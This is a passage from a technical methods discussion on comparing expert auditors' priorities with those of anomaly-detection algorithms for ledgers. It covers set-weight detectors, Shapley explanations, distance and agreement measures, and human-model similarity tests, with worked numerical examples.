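### How many experts to ask

A comparison with only one expert cannot show whether the algorithm differs from the expert more than two experts usually differ from each other. It therefore needs at least two experts, but two give only one pair to compare. Five give ten pairs, and ten give 45.

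A small panel can also miss a common point of view. Suppose one auditor in four uses a very different agenda from the rest. A random panel of five has a 24 per cent chance of including none of them, and a panel of ten has a 6 per cent chance. Colleagues who trained together are not a random sample, so the real risk is probably higher, and recruiting from several firms would help.

How many auditors to ask depends on the claim. A team that wants to know whether a tool covers what the team considers important can ask its own members, even if there are only three. Anyone claiming that an algorithm departs from expert practice should ask at least ten or so auditors and report their agendas separately before merging them. If half the auditors care only about tax and half only about inventory, an average of their agendas describes none of them.

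### Recording the agenda before showing the algorithm's results

An auditor who has already seen what the algorithm flagged may unconsciously adjust the agenda to match. The comparison would then show agreement that the algorithm had caused.

Mock and Turner found signs of a similar effect. Most of their auditors could see the sample sizes in the existing audit plan, while a separate group could not. The plan called for 439 confirmations. Among auditors who saw evidence of strong controls, those with the plan recommended 337 on average, and those without it recommended 205. Recommendations for packing slips and postings were also closer to the plan when auditors could see it, and only those for prices did not differ. The group without the plan also had a shorter version of the case and a different time limit, and did not have to write down its reasons, so the plan may not account for the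 whole difference. Still, if seeing a number in a colleague's plan can have this effect, seeing a computer's ranked list plausibly can too.

The researcher should record the auditor's agenda after the auditor has learned about the client and the purpose of the test, since both affect which features matter, but before the auditor sees any of the algorithm's scores, flags or explanations. The researcher then dates the record and leaves it unchanged. If the auditor has second thoughts after seeing the results, these go in a second record with the reason for each change. The auditor may have noticed a real omission or only deferred to the algorithm, and nobody can check which if the new agenda has overwritten the old one.

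This does not help with auditors who have used the same tool for years and have absorbed its priorities. A researcher could instead look for decisions in files that predate the tool, or recruit auditors who have never used it.

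## Extracting the algorithm's agenda

Once the auditor's agenda is recorded, the algorithm's agenda must be expressed in the same form, as weights on sets of features, before the two can be compared. Boersma and colleagues built a detector that contains these weights, so anyone can read them. Most detectors lack them, and researchers have to infer from the output which features matter.

### Scoring an entry by the size of its group

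The detector gives an object a high score if its group, the smallest category that contains it, has few members. If there are n of them under a given agenda, the *outlier degree* is

outdeg = exp(−γ·n)²

where γ is a positive number that determines how fast the score falls as groups get larger. The square only doubles γ, so the formula is the same as e^(−2γn).

The program repeats this for every agenda on its list and averages the results. With γ at 0.05 and three agendas from the invented ledger, four of the processes get these scores, with group sizes in brackets:

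| Process | {tax} | {tax, revenue, other expenses} | All six accounts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a4 | 0.90 (1) | 0.90 (1) | 0.90 (1) | 0.90 |
| a6 | 0.37 (10) | 0.90 (1) | 0.90 (1) | 0.73 |
| a7 | 0.37 (10) | 0.61 (5) | 0.90 (1) | 0.63 |
| a1 | 0.37 (10) | 0.61 (5) | 0.74 (3) | 0.57 |

This unsupervised version needs no examples of known outliers. It counts group members instead of deriving the whole concept lattice, so it can handle larger tables than earlier detectors based on formal concept analysis.

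In effect, γ determines whether one very odd feature is enough to make an entry suspicious or whether the entry has to be fairly rare throughout. For example, one entry might be alone under one agenda and in groups of ten under two others, while another is in groups of four under all three. With γ at 0.5, the first scores 0.12 and the second 0.02. With γ at 0.01, they score 0.87 and 0.92, so the order reverses. An auditor would have a view on this choice, but Boersma and colleagues drew γ at random between 0 and 1 and left its optimisation to future work.

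The unsupervised version gives every agenda on the list the same weight, so its agenda depends on the designers' list and not on the data. Equal weights also favour extreme single values over unusual combinations. Six accounts give 22 candidate agendas: the six single accounts, the 15 pairs and the full set. An entry whose tax share is far from every other entry's is alone under {tax}, the five pairs that include tax, and the full set, which makes seven agendas. An entry that combines two ordinary values in an unusual way may be alone under only two, that pair and the full set. In a ledger, the average would therefore rank an unusual pairing of accounts well below an extreme share.

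### Choosing which agendas to consider

Boersma and colleagues suggest three ways to keep the list of agendas short. The simplest, which they used in their experiments, allows only small sets and the full set. They argue that people compare things on a few features at a time, and that small agendas are easier to read. The list can still be long. If only single accounts, pairs and the full set are allowed, a ledger with 300 accounts has 45,151 agendas.

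Designers can also start from the sets that an expert auditor considers important, but this can spoil a comparison with that auditor. If every candidate set comes from the auditor's list, the algorithm can only give weight to sets the auditor named, so some agreement is guaranteed. The candidates should include many sets that the auditor did not name.

An adaptive search starts with single features, learns their weights, drops those with very low weights, and then tries combinations of the rest. It repeats this until all the new combinations get low weights or it reaches the full set. If 20 of the 300 accounts remain after the first round, there are only 190 pairs to try. Boersma and colleagues acknowledge that this method assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a feature that is unimportant by itself is unlikely to matter in combination. The assumption fails for two busy accounts that almost never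 appear in the same entry. Each looks ordinary alone, so the search could drop both before trying the pair.

### Learning the weights

The supervised version learns a separate weight for each agenda from entries that somebody has already labelled as outliers or normal. With w(Y) for the weight of agenda Y, an entry's score is the weighted average

outdeg(a) = Σ w(Y)·outdeg(a, Y) / Σ w(Y).

Training starts from random weights, so two runs can end with different agendas. The program scores all the labelled entries and calculates the total error with a *loss function*. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats, a procedure called gradient descent. When counting the members of a group, the program leaves out the known outliers, so an entry's score depends on how many normal entries are similar to it.

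The preprint gives this loss function:

loss = Σ outdeg² over the outliers + Σ (1 − outdeg)² / bal over the normal entries

Here bal is the number of training entries divided by the number of outliers. The formula appears to be the wrong way round, because it penalises high scores for outliers and low scores for normal entries. With ten entries, one of them an outlier, a good detector that gives the outlier 0.9 and the others 0.1 has a loss of 1.54, while a useless one that gives the outlier 0.1 and the others 0.9 has a loss of only 0.02. Swapping the two squared terms fixes this. The trained detector ranks outliers above normal entries on most datasets, so the program probably used the right version and only the printed formula is wrong. Anyone who reimplements the method can check the published code.

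The divisor is sensible because without it the many normal entries would outweigh the few outliers. In the mammogram data, with 260 outliers among 11,183 entries, bal is 43. An error on one outlier then counts as much as equally large errors on 43 normal entries. An audit team could set this ratio itself, depending on how much it minds false alarms.

In the framework paper, Boersma and colleagues suggest turning the final weights into a mass function by taking their absolute values and dividing each by their sum. The absolute values are necessary because training can produce negative weights. Acar and colleagues interpret a negative weight as a sign that an agenda's categories are the opposite of what the task needs, as when the user wants abnormally high values and the detector finds abnormally low ones.

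Dropping the minus signs can make opposite agendas look identical. Suppose an auditor labels a6 an outlier and a7 normal, and the only candidate sets are {tax, revenue, other expenses} and the full set of six accounts. Process a6 is alone under both, so it scores 0.90 whatever the weights are. Process a7 scores 0.61 under the three accounts and 0.90 under the full set. The loss is lowest when a7 scores zero, which happens with weights of 3.03 on the three accounts and −2.03 on the full set. Taking absolute values gives a mass function with 0.6 on the three accounts and 0.4 on the full set, the same as if the weights had been 3.03 and 2.03.

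An auditor who cares about those three accounts, and puts 0.4 on the full set as a precaution, would have exactly this agenda. But the auditor finds an entry more suspicious if it stands alone under all six accounts, while the algorithm treats it as less suspicious. It would be safer to rule out negative weights during training, or to publish the signs along with the mass function.

If the labels come from the auditors' own past decisions, the algorithm will partly learn those auditors' priorities, so its agreement with them is to be expected. Learning from reviews may also do little to widen the range of anomalies it finds. In a test by Gronewald and colleagues on a public synthetic ledger, feeding reviewers' verdicts back to a detector raised the anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of kinds of anomaly found, out of eight, rose only from 2.7 to 3.0.

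### How well the detector works

The usual measure of a detector is its *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen normal entry. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Boersma and colleagues calculated it for their 27 benchmark datasets and took the results for competing detectors from ADBench, a 2022 comparison. The best competing detector without labels was Isolation Forest, which looks for entries that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. The best with labels was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

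| Dataset | Agendas, equal weights | Isolation Forest | Agendas, learned weights | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 27 | 0.899 | 0.829 | 0.944 | 0.989 |
| Card payments | 0.950 | 0.904 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| Mammograms | 0.897 | 0.864 | 0.943 | 0.936 |
| Vertebral | 0.679 | 0.367 | 0.579 | 0.993 |

Learning the weights usually improved the ranking, but made it worse on the vertebral data. When labels are available, choosing readable weights means accepting a less accurate ranking. On average, the agenda method put 5.6 per cent of pairs of outliers and normal entries in the wrong order, compared with 1.1 per cent for XGBoost.

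The unsupervised version is probably competitive with the common methods, but its reported lead does not show that it is better. Boersma and colleagues reported its best run on each dataset from between 38 and 76 attempts, using 19 different numbers of intervals with two to four runs for each. They did not select the competing methods' scores this way. One dataset, lympho, has 148 entries and six outliers, so a test set with a fifth of the data contains about 30 entries and one outlier. Purely random scores would rank that outlier first, for a perfect AUC of 1, in one run out of 30. Over 38 such runs, the chance of at least one perfect result is 72 per cent. The detector's reported AUC on lympho is 1. On the much larger mammogram data, the best run scored 0.897, while another with the same number of intervals scored 0.879.

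An algorithm with a high AUC can also produce a very long list of false alarms when outliers are rare. In the card payment data, flagging 1 per cent of the honest payments would mean 2,843 false alarms, almost six times the number of fraudulent payments.

As of 2026, no detector for unlabelled tables is clearly the best. ADBench compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets and, as Gronewald and colleagues summarise it, found no unsupervised algorithm statistically better than the rest. Performance depended on whether an algorithm's assumptions suited the kind of anomaly. Newer work uses models trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, OutFormer, which needs no further training on a new table and has the best average rank of the 12 methods compared on ADBench. But its lead over k-nearest neighbours, a much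 older method that scores an entry by its distance from similar ones, was not statistically significant. On the mammogram data OutFormer scored 0.822 and k-nearest neighbours 0.876. These detectors learned from normal entries only, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Boersma and colleagues. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) also counts Isolation Forest and nearest-neighbour methods among the competitive baselines.

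The best algorithm depends partly on how many anomalies have labels. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 algorithms in more than 700,000 experiments. On tables, methods designed for very few labels did best when only 1 per cent of the anomalies had labels. At 10 per cent, CatBoost, a general-purpose method that also combines decision trees, had overtaken them. An audit firm with a good archive of confirmed errors would therefore do well to use a general classifier, but this has no weights on sets of features to compare with an auditor's.

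### The mammogram example

The mammogram data are the best place to see a learned agenda at work. Each entry is an object on a scan, and the outliers are clusters of microcalcifications, which can be a sign of breast cancer. There are six measurements: area, average grey level, strength of the edge, noise, contrast and shape. Boersma and colleagues used 55 intervals for each and compared equal weights with learned ones:

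| | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.879 | 0.926 |
| Calcifications detected | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| False alarms among normal objects | 19.1% | 5.9% |

The test set contained about 52 calcifications and 2,185 normal objects, so learning reduced the detections from 44 to 41 and the false alarms from about 417 to 129. This could suit an auditor with limited time, since about one flag in four would be right instead of one in ten, but a radiologist might reject it because it misses three more calcifications. The paper does not state the cut-off for flagging an entry. With a lower cut-off, the learned weights might have kept all 44 detections but produced some more false alarms.

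These are the six largest learned weights:

| Agenda | Weight |
|---|---|
| All six measurements | 39.4 |
| Noise and contrast | 16.8 |
| Contrast and shape | 15.6 |
| Noise and shape | 11.2 |
| Area and grey level | 6.9 |
| Area and contrast | 5.2 |

The full set has by far the largest weight, but it gives the same 39.4 points to so many entries that the pairs affect the order more. For a comparison with an expert, it would help to report how much each agenda's contribution varies between entries as well as its weight. Otherwise, an auditor who puts a little precautionary weight on the full set could seem to disagree strongly with an algorithm that ranks entries much the same way.

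The published weights are also incomplete. One calcification, entry 3335, has a score of 1.034. A weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1 unless some weights are negative, and the paper lists only the largest positive contributions. Entry 7928 allows a rough estimate of what is missing. Its listed contributions total 42.6 and its score is 0.5165, so the sum of all the weights is at most about 82, but the positive weights in the tables add up to 108. If the printed figures are right, the negative weights must come to at least 25, and a reader trying to extract the algorithm's agenda cannot tell which sets they belong to.

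Entry 1105 is a calcification that the detector largely missed. It has no similar entries under the full set of measurements, but it has many under nearly every individual measurement and pair. With equal weights it scored 0.047, slightly below the average for all entries. The learned weights raised its score to 0.40, almost entirely because of the full set. Two normal objects, 7928 and 3607, still scored higher, so any cut-off low enough to catch entry 1105 would flag them too. A combination of three, four or five measurements may set it apart, but the list of candidates included no combinations of those sizes.

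Entry 3607 is a normal object that scored 0.55 with equal weights and 0.88 with learned ones. Its area is exceptionally large, and no training entry falls in the same interval. The same is true of its noise level. It is therefore alone under the 12 of 22 agendas that include area or noise, which gives the score of 0.55. Learning raised the score because two of the most heavily weighted pairs include noise. The object is unusual, but it isn't a calcification. A radiologist who reads that it stands out for its area and noise can look at the scan and dismiss it quickly, and an auditor could do the same with an unusually large but properly documented purchase.

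### Features of models without readable weights

For detectors such as XGBoost or a neural network, researchers usually estimate how much each feature contributed to a score. The most common approach uses *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the score is the payout. Write v(S) for the average score when the model gets an entry's real values for the features in S and typical values for all the others. With d features, the share of feature i is

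φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The formula adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that feature i makes.

In a model with only two features, tax and revenue, an entry might score 0.1 on average if the model gets neither real value, 0.3 with tax alone, 0.2 with revenue alone, and 0.9 with both. Tax adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.45. Revenue adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.35. The two shares add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

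To get an agenda for the whole model, a researcher can average the absolute shares over many entries and divide by the total. For this one entry, the result is 0.56 on {tax} and 0.44 on {revenue}. But most of the score came from the combination. Tax alone added 0.2, revenue alone added 0.1, and having both present added another 0.5. Shapley values split that 0.5 equally between the two accounts, as the pignistic transformation splits a set's weight among its members. The researcher can just as easily keep the 0.5 separate and divide all three amounts by the total score of 0.8. This gives 0.25 on {tax}, 0.125 on {revenue} and 0.625 on {tax, revenue}, which is a proper mass function and much closer to what the model did. However, the problem with minus signs returns when joint effects are negative.

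Someone also has to decide what "typical values" are. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that Shapley values are a family of measures, one for each choice of background data. If the background is the whole ledger, the personnel expenses account may explain most of a payroll entry's score. If it is other payroll entries, the same account explains almost nothing, because they all use it. An auditor who compares entries with others of the same kind would want the second background, and the researcher should ask the auditor which to use before running the calculation.

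Researchers have already applied such methods to accounts. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes RESHAPE, a variant of the SHAP method for estimating Shapley values. RESHAPE shows auditors which attributes led a neural network to flag an accounting record. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) combines SHAP with Isolation Forest for internal auditors at banks. Experts found that the explanations improved their confidence and documentation, but the paper leaves tests on real bank data to future work.

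*Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (2026) puts a model's features in words that auditors use, which would be useful in any comparison with them. For one company with anomalous financial statements, the paper lists the five variables that best explain the anomaly, including short-term provisions, fixed assets and deferred tax liabilities. It then translates them into standard reporting categories and finds matching criticisms in past audit reports, for instance that a company had made no provision for pending sales tax. This does not establish that the model had found the same problem as the auditors.

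### Do the explanations match what the model used?

An explanation can sound right to an expert and still be wrong about the model, and researchers seldom check whether it is. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) cites a finding by Zafar and Wu that more than 80 per cent of studies on explaining fraud detection use the model's accuracy as a substitute for testing the explanations. It also cites a warning that SHAP explanations can change from one run to the next.

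The clearest failure appears in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025), a mathematical study of two sensors with related readings. Only the second sensor was faulty. In some cases, a test based on Shapley values identified the healthy sensor as faulty, and the chance of this mistake approached certainty as the fault grew. A simpler test that used only one term of the Shapley formula was wrong much less often. When the readings were independent, the two tests made errors equally often.

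Accounts are never independent in this sense, because the debits in an entry must equal the credits. Every ledger therefore has the kind of dependence that caused errors in the sensor study. Nobody seems to have repeated that study with journal entries, so it is unknown how often the wrong account would be blamed.

A list of features also cannot express some patterns. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) applied SHAP to a model for detecting money laundering. The main features were the value of a transaction, the year and the day of the week. A high value could equally point to theft, laundering or a legitimate transfer by a rich customer. Launderers can often be recognised by how their transactions connect, for instance when one account sends money to many others, but no single feature of one transaction captures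 that. The agendas of Boersma and colleagues have the same limit, unless the table has a column that describes the connections.

Language models add a newer kind of explanation. *AuditCopilot* (2025) had general-purpose models flag entries in a real, anonymised ledger and a synthetic one, and give their reasons in ordinary language. The models detected anomalies about as well as classic machine-learning methods. Their reasons are easier to read than a chart of Shapley values, but they are also text generated by the model and may not describe what produced the flag. Even a model that detects anomalies well might cite an unusual tax account in an entry that it would have flagged anyway because of a word in the description.

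Changing the entry is a more direct test. Suppose the stated reason for flagging a7 is its inventory credit, which is a quarter of the credit side. A researcher can move that quarter to revenue, which turns a7 into an ordinary sale like a1, and run the model again. If the model still flags the entry, inventory was not the reason, or at least not the only one. If the flag disappears, the result supports the explanation, though the model may have reacted to the split credit rather than to inventory. Moving the quarter to a third account would help distinguish these two possibilities. The altered entry must still balance, or the model may flag it as impossible. The same test works for Shapley values and learned weights.

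A researcher can also use the method of Boersma and colleagues to copy another detector. The detector scores several thousand entries, its flags serve as the labels, and gradient descent finds the weights that best reproduce them. This gives a mass function for XGBoost, OutFormer or a language model, in the same form as the auditor's and with combinations intact. The researcher should then test the copy on fresh entries by counting how many of the detector's flags it reproduces and how many it adds. Overall agreement is a misleading measure because, if the detector flags one entry in a hundred, a copy that never flags anything agrees with it 99 per cent of the time. If the copy misses half of the detector's flags, the detector depends on something that none of the candidate agendas contains, and there is no point in comparing the copy's weights with an auditor's or another detector's.

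## Measuring how far apart the two are

An auditor and an algorithm can differ in their agendas, in how they group the entries, and in which entries they flag. Each needs its own measure, because agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the others. If a process is flagged when it is alone in its group, the agendas {tax} and {tax, cost of sales} flag the same two processes on the invented ledger, a4 and a10. But {tax} puts the other ten in one group, while {tax, cost of sales} splits them into groups of six and four.

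### The distance between two agendas

The overlap between two sets of accounts is the number of accounts in both, divided by the number in at least one of them. {tax} and {tax, revenue} have an overlap of 1/2, and {tax} and the full set of six accounts have an overlap of 1/6. In 2001, Anne-Laure Jousselme, Dominic Grenier and Éloi Bossé used this overlap to define a distance between mass functions. For two mass functions m and m′, the formula, which *A Distance Measure for Random Permutation Set* (2025) sets out in matrix form, is

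d(m, m′) = √[ ½ · Σ D(A, B) · (m(A) − m′(A)) · (m(B) − m′(B)) ],

where D(A, B) is the overlap between the sets A and B. The sum covers every ordered pair of sets, including each set paired with itself.

Boersma and colleagues suggested using such a distance to compare agendas, but did not calculate one. Their three invented auditors provide numbers to try it on. Suppose that one of them is the expert and that the other two agendas come from algorithms:

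| | Weights |
|---|---|
| Auditor | {tax} 0.6; all six accounts 0.4 |
| Algorithm A | {tax} 0.5; {tax, revenue} 0.3; all six accounts 0.2 |
| Algorithm B | {tax, revenue, other expenses} 0.9; all six accounts 0.1 |

The auditor's weights minus those of Algorithm A are 0.1 on {tax}, −0.3 on {tax, revenue} and 0.2 on the full set. Each set overlaps completely with itself, so the squares of these differences count in full and add up to 0.14. The products for different sets count in proportion to their overlap:

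- {tax} and {tax, revenue}: 0.1 × (−0.3) × 1/2 = −0.015
- {tax} and the full set: 0.1 × 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.003
- {tax, revenue} and the full set: −0.3 × 0.2 × 1/3 = −0.020

These add up to −0.032 and count twice, once for each order of the pair. The whole sum is therefore 0.077. Half of that is 0.038, and the square root is 0.20. The same calculation for Algorithm B gives 0.59. If the formula left out overlap between different sets, the distances would be 0.26 and 0.79. The actual distances are smaller because all the sets include tax.

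The distance is popular partly because it behaves like an ordinary distance. *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021) cites a proof by Bouchard and colleagues that it is a true metric. This means the distance is zero only if the two agendas are identical, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third agenda is never shorter.

The distances are still easy to misread, because a small difference can produce a large number. When both agendas are crisp, the distance is the square root of (1 − overlap), so {tax} and {tax, revenue} are 0.71 apart even though they differ by only one account.

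Agendas that spread their weight thinly can also look closer than they are. Suppose an auditor gives a third of the weight each to {tax}, {revenue} and {other expenses}, while an algorithm gives a third each to {cost of sales}, {personnel expenses} and {inventory}. The two have no account in common but are only 0.58 apart, about as far as the original auditor is from Algorithm B, which also uses tax. Conflict, the share of combined weight on pairs of sets with nothing in common, is 1 for the thinly spread agendas and 0 for the original auditor and Algorithm B, so it separates the two cases. But conflict alone would miss every difference between the original auditor and Algorithm B. *Generalized Evidence Theory* (2014) describes Liu's proposal to use conflict together with a distance for this kind of reason.

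Another weakness is that the formula treats all separate accounts as equally unrelated. *Belief functions on ordered frames of discernment* (2022) makes this objection for options with a natural order, where the distance is 1 between neighbours and also between opposite ends. In a ledger, {revenue} is 1 away from both {cost of sales} and {personnel expenses}, although sales entries usually involve both revenue and cost of sales. *Complementary Lipschitz continuity results for the distribution of intersections or unions* (2018) explains that researchers can replace the overlaps with another measure of similarity between sets. They could give partial credit for accounts that often appear in the same entries, but they should decide how much before they see the result.

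The distance also depends on the number of accounts. If the ledger had 300 accounts instead of six and the weights stayed the same, the distances to Algorithms A and B would be 0.23 and 0.67. A firm should therefore be careful when comparing distances across clients whose ledgers differ greatly in size.

### Which accounts cause the gap

A single distance doesn't show where the disagreement lies. The pignistic transformation, which shares each set's weight equally among its members, gives one number per account. Boersma and colleagues calculated these for their three agendas:

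| Account | Auditor | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Revenue | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Other expenses | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Cost of sales, personnel expenses and inventory, each | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The auditor and Algorithm A give tax almost the same importance, and the main difference is that the algorithm gives more to revenue. Algorithm B gives tax less than half the importance that the auditor does. It gives equal importance to tax, revenue and other expenses, while the auditor has no special interest in revenue or other expenses.

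These numbers are easier to discuss with an auditor than a distance, but they don't show whether the weight was on accounts in combination or separately. Suppose an auditor puts all the weight on {tax, revenue} because unusual pairings of the two are suspicious. An algorithm that puts half on {tax} and half on {revenue} has the same pignistic values, 0.5 for each account, even though the distance between the two agendas is 0.5. It is best to calculate the distance first and then use the transformation to look for what causes it. If the distance is large but the values per account are similar, the disagreement is probably about combinations.

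### Whether one agenda is finer than the other

An auditor may care less about distance than about whether the algorithm makes all the distinctions the auditor would make. Boersma and colleagues define an *upward restricted order* that can show this. It uses families of sets that are closed upwards, meaning that if a set of accounts is in the family, so is every set that contains it. For example, all the sets that include both tax and revenue form such a family. One agenda is coarser than another, or equal to it, if it never gives an upward-closed family more weight than the other does.

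More simply, one agenda is coarser than another if moving weight only from sets to their subsets can turn the second into the first. Boersma and colleagues left open whether this condition is equivalent to their order, but the equivalence follows from a 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen.

The auditor and Algorithm A are *incomparable*, as two families are enough to show:

| Family of sets | Auditor | Algorithm A |
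|---|---|---|
| The full set only | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All sets that include tax and revenue | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Neither the auditor's agenda nor Algorithm A's is coarser than the other, because the auditor gives more weight to the full set and Algorithm A gives more weight to the sets that include tax and revenue. The agendas of the auditor and Algorithm B are also incomparable, for the same kind of reason.

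This affects which categories the stability method keeps. With a threshold of 0.3, it keeps the auditor's finest categories, in which nine processes each have a category to themselves, and Algorithm A's categories for {tax, revenue}, in which three do. With a threshold of 0.45, only two processes are alone in the auditor's categories, but three are still alone in Algorithm A's. Which agenda makes more distinctions therefore depends on the threshold.

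Boersma and colleagues proved that when two agendas are comparable, the coarser one produces coarser or equal categories at every threshold. So if the algorithm's agenda is the finer one and both use the same threshold, every entry that is alone in the auditor's categories is also alone in the algorithm's. A small distance between the agendas does not guarantee this. But real agendas with weight on many sets will often be incomparable.

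### Comparing groups and flags

With a threshold of 0.5, the auditor sorts by {tax} and Algorithm B by {tax, revenue, other expenses}. We can compare their groups by counting the pairs of processes on which they agree. Twelve processes make 66 pairs. The auditor puts 45 pairs in the same group, and Algorithm B puts 13 of those 45 in the same group and no other pairs. They agree on these 13 and on the 21 pairs that both keep apart, for a total of 34 of 66, or 52 per cent.

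Some of this agreement would happen by chance. The *adjusted Rand index* corrects for it by asking how many pairs two random groupings with the same group sizes would both keep together. Here the expected number is 45 × 13 / 66 = 8.86. The index divides the excess over this number by the largest excess possible, taking the average of 45 and 13 as the maximum:

(13 − 8.86) / (29 − 8.86) = 0.21.

Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

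For flags, the usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*. *CUAAudit* (2026), which examines how consistently AI models judge whether other AI systems have completed a computer task, gives it as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The auditor flags a4 and a10, and Algorithm B flags a4, a6, a9 and a10. They agree on ten of the twelve processes, so p_o is 0.83. Two judges who flag two and four processes at random would agree 61 per cent of the time, so κ is 0.57.

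One disagreement comes from the copying error in a9. Correcting that row raises the adjusted Rand index to 0.30 and κ to 0.75. With only twelve processes, a single wrong row can change the result considerably.

Neither measure shows who is making the finer distinctions. In this example, the auditor keeps all 32 disputed pairs together while Algorithm B separates them, and only the algorithm raises the two disputed flags. The scores would be the same if the roles were reversed, but the auditor would then be right to worry about entries the algorithm misses. A report should therefore also give the disagreements in each direction.

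The measures can point in quite different directions. These results use the original table of shares and a threshold of 0.5:

| Agendas compared | Distance | Adjusted Rand index | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor and Algorithm A | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Auditor and Algorithm B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| {tax} and {tax, cost of sales} | 0.71 | 0.36 | 1 |
| {tax} 0.51 with all six 0.49, and {tax} 0.49 with all six 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

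The last two agendas are almost the same, but one falls just above the threshold for the finest categories and the other just below it. As a result, one flags nine processes and the other flags two. The agendas {tax} and {tax, cost of sales} are much further apart but flag exactly the same processes.

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar outside auditing when it compared how people and language models rated sentences. The models' ratings were fairly close to people's, but the models' patterns of similarity between sentences matched people's much less well than one person's matched another's.

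In a real ledger, raw agreement on flags is almost useless because nearly all entries are unflagged. Gronewald and colleagues argue that what matters is which entries are among the first k, where k is the number the auditor will review. Suppose an auditor and an algorithm each pick 100 entries from a ledger of 279,975 and have 50 in common. Their raw agreement is 99.96 per cent, but κ is 0.50. Making both lists the same length also prevents an arbitrary cut-off from creating a disagreement.

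### When there is no list of features

Some detectors use features that an auditor would not recognise. A neural network may turn the text of an entry into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds of numbers, none of which stands for tax or revenue. Researchers can still compare the network's groupings with a person's by checking whether items with similar embeddings are also the ones the person judges to be similar.

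The most common test is the *odd-one-out* task, in which a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes the version for models, in which researchers find the two most similar embeddings and count the remaining item as the model's choice. Random guessing would match the person's choice a third of the time. Given a1, a4 and a6 from the toy ledger, someone who looks only at tax would pick a4, and someone who looks only at inventory would pick a6, without either having to name an account.

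Much of this research uses THINGS, a database with 4.7 million such judgements from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. People do not always agree, so even a perfect model could match only about 68 per cent of their answers. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested representations from language models on THINGS. The representations predicted people's choices, but less accurately than this limit.

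Researchers have to choose this limit carefully. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, use a ceiling of 86 per cent for THINGS, based on how consistent answers are when the question is repeated. A model that matched 65 per cent of choices would look mediocre against that ceiling, though nearly perfect against the lower limit. Agreement between auditors is the right limit for finding out whether an algorithm differs from an auditor more than a colleague would.

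Athreya and Malladi tested 45 vision models on four grouping tasks. In one of them, recognising objects from silhouettes, 34 models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four matched how consistently people made errors on the same images. Models that did well on one task often did not do well on another, and rank correlations between tasks were only 0.15 to 0.62. So a detector's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it sorts entries as an auditor would. A test on photographs is unlikely to help much, so the auditor and the detector need to sort journal entries.

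The closest precedent for such a test is a study by Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026), *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, in which policy experts arranged 20 statements at a time on a canvas, with similar statements close together. For each statement, the researchers checked which of two others the expert had placed closer, and compared the answers with those of 32 embedding models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best models' agreement with experts was lower than the experts' agreement with each other by 0.18 for statements about Danish welfare, 0.27 for responsible AI and 0.16 for American government uses of AI. Gaps on this scale are twice the difference in how often the answers matched, so a gap of 0.27 means that experts agreed with each other about 13 percentage points more often than with the model.

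The models mostly failed by relying on shared words and topics. Experts placed a complaint about heavy central regulation near one about how long it takes to revise the Budget Law, because they saw both as the same institutional problem. The best model placed the complaint about regulation nearer to a statement about social inequality. A detector that reads entry descriptions could similarly separate two payments that have the same purpose but different wording.

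Even these experts did not form very similar groups. On the Danish data, the adjusted Rand index averaged only 0.33 between pairs of experts who had arranged the same statements. The 0.21 between the auditor and Algorithm B therefore looks less alarming, although the two figures come from very different material.

How similar two items seem also depends on which other items are shown with them. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) found that accounting for the surrounding images raised one model's agreement with people from 0.60 to 0.69. An auditor and an algorithm should therefore see the same selection of entries.

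The algorithm and the expert should also answer the same kind of question. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), a language model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the similarities derived from people's choices. When the researchers asked the same model to rate pairs, its ratings accounted for only 14 per cent. That result comes from an older model, but using one format for both easily avoids the problem.

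### Agreement that isn't real

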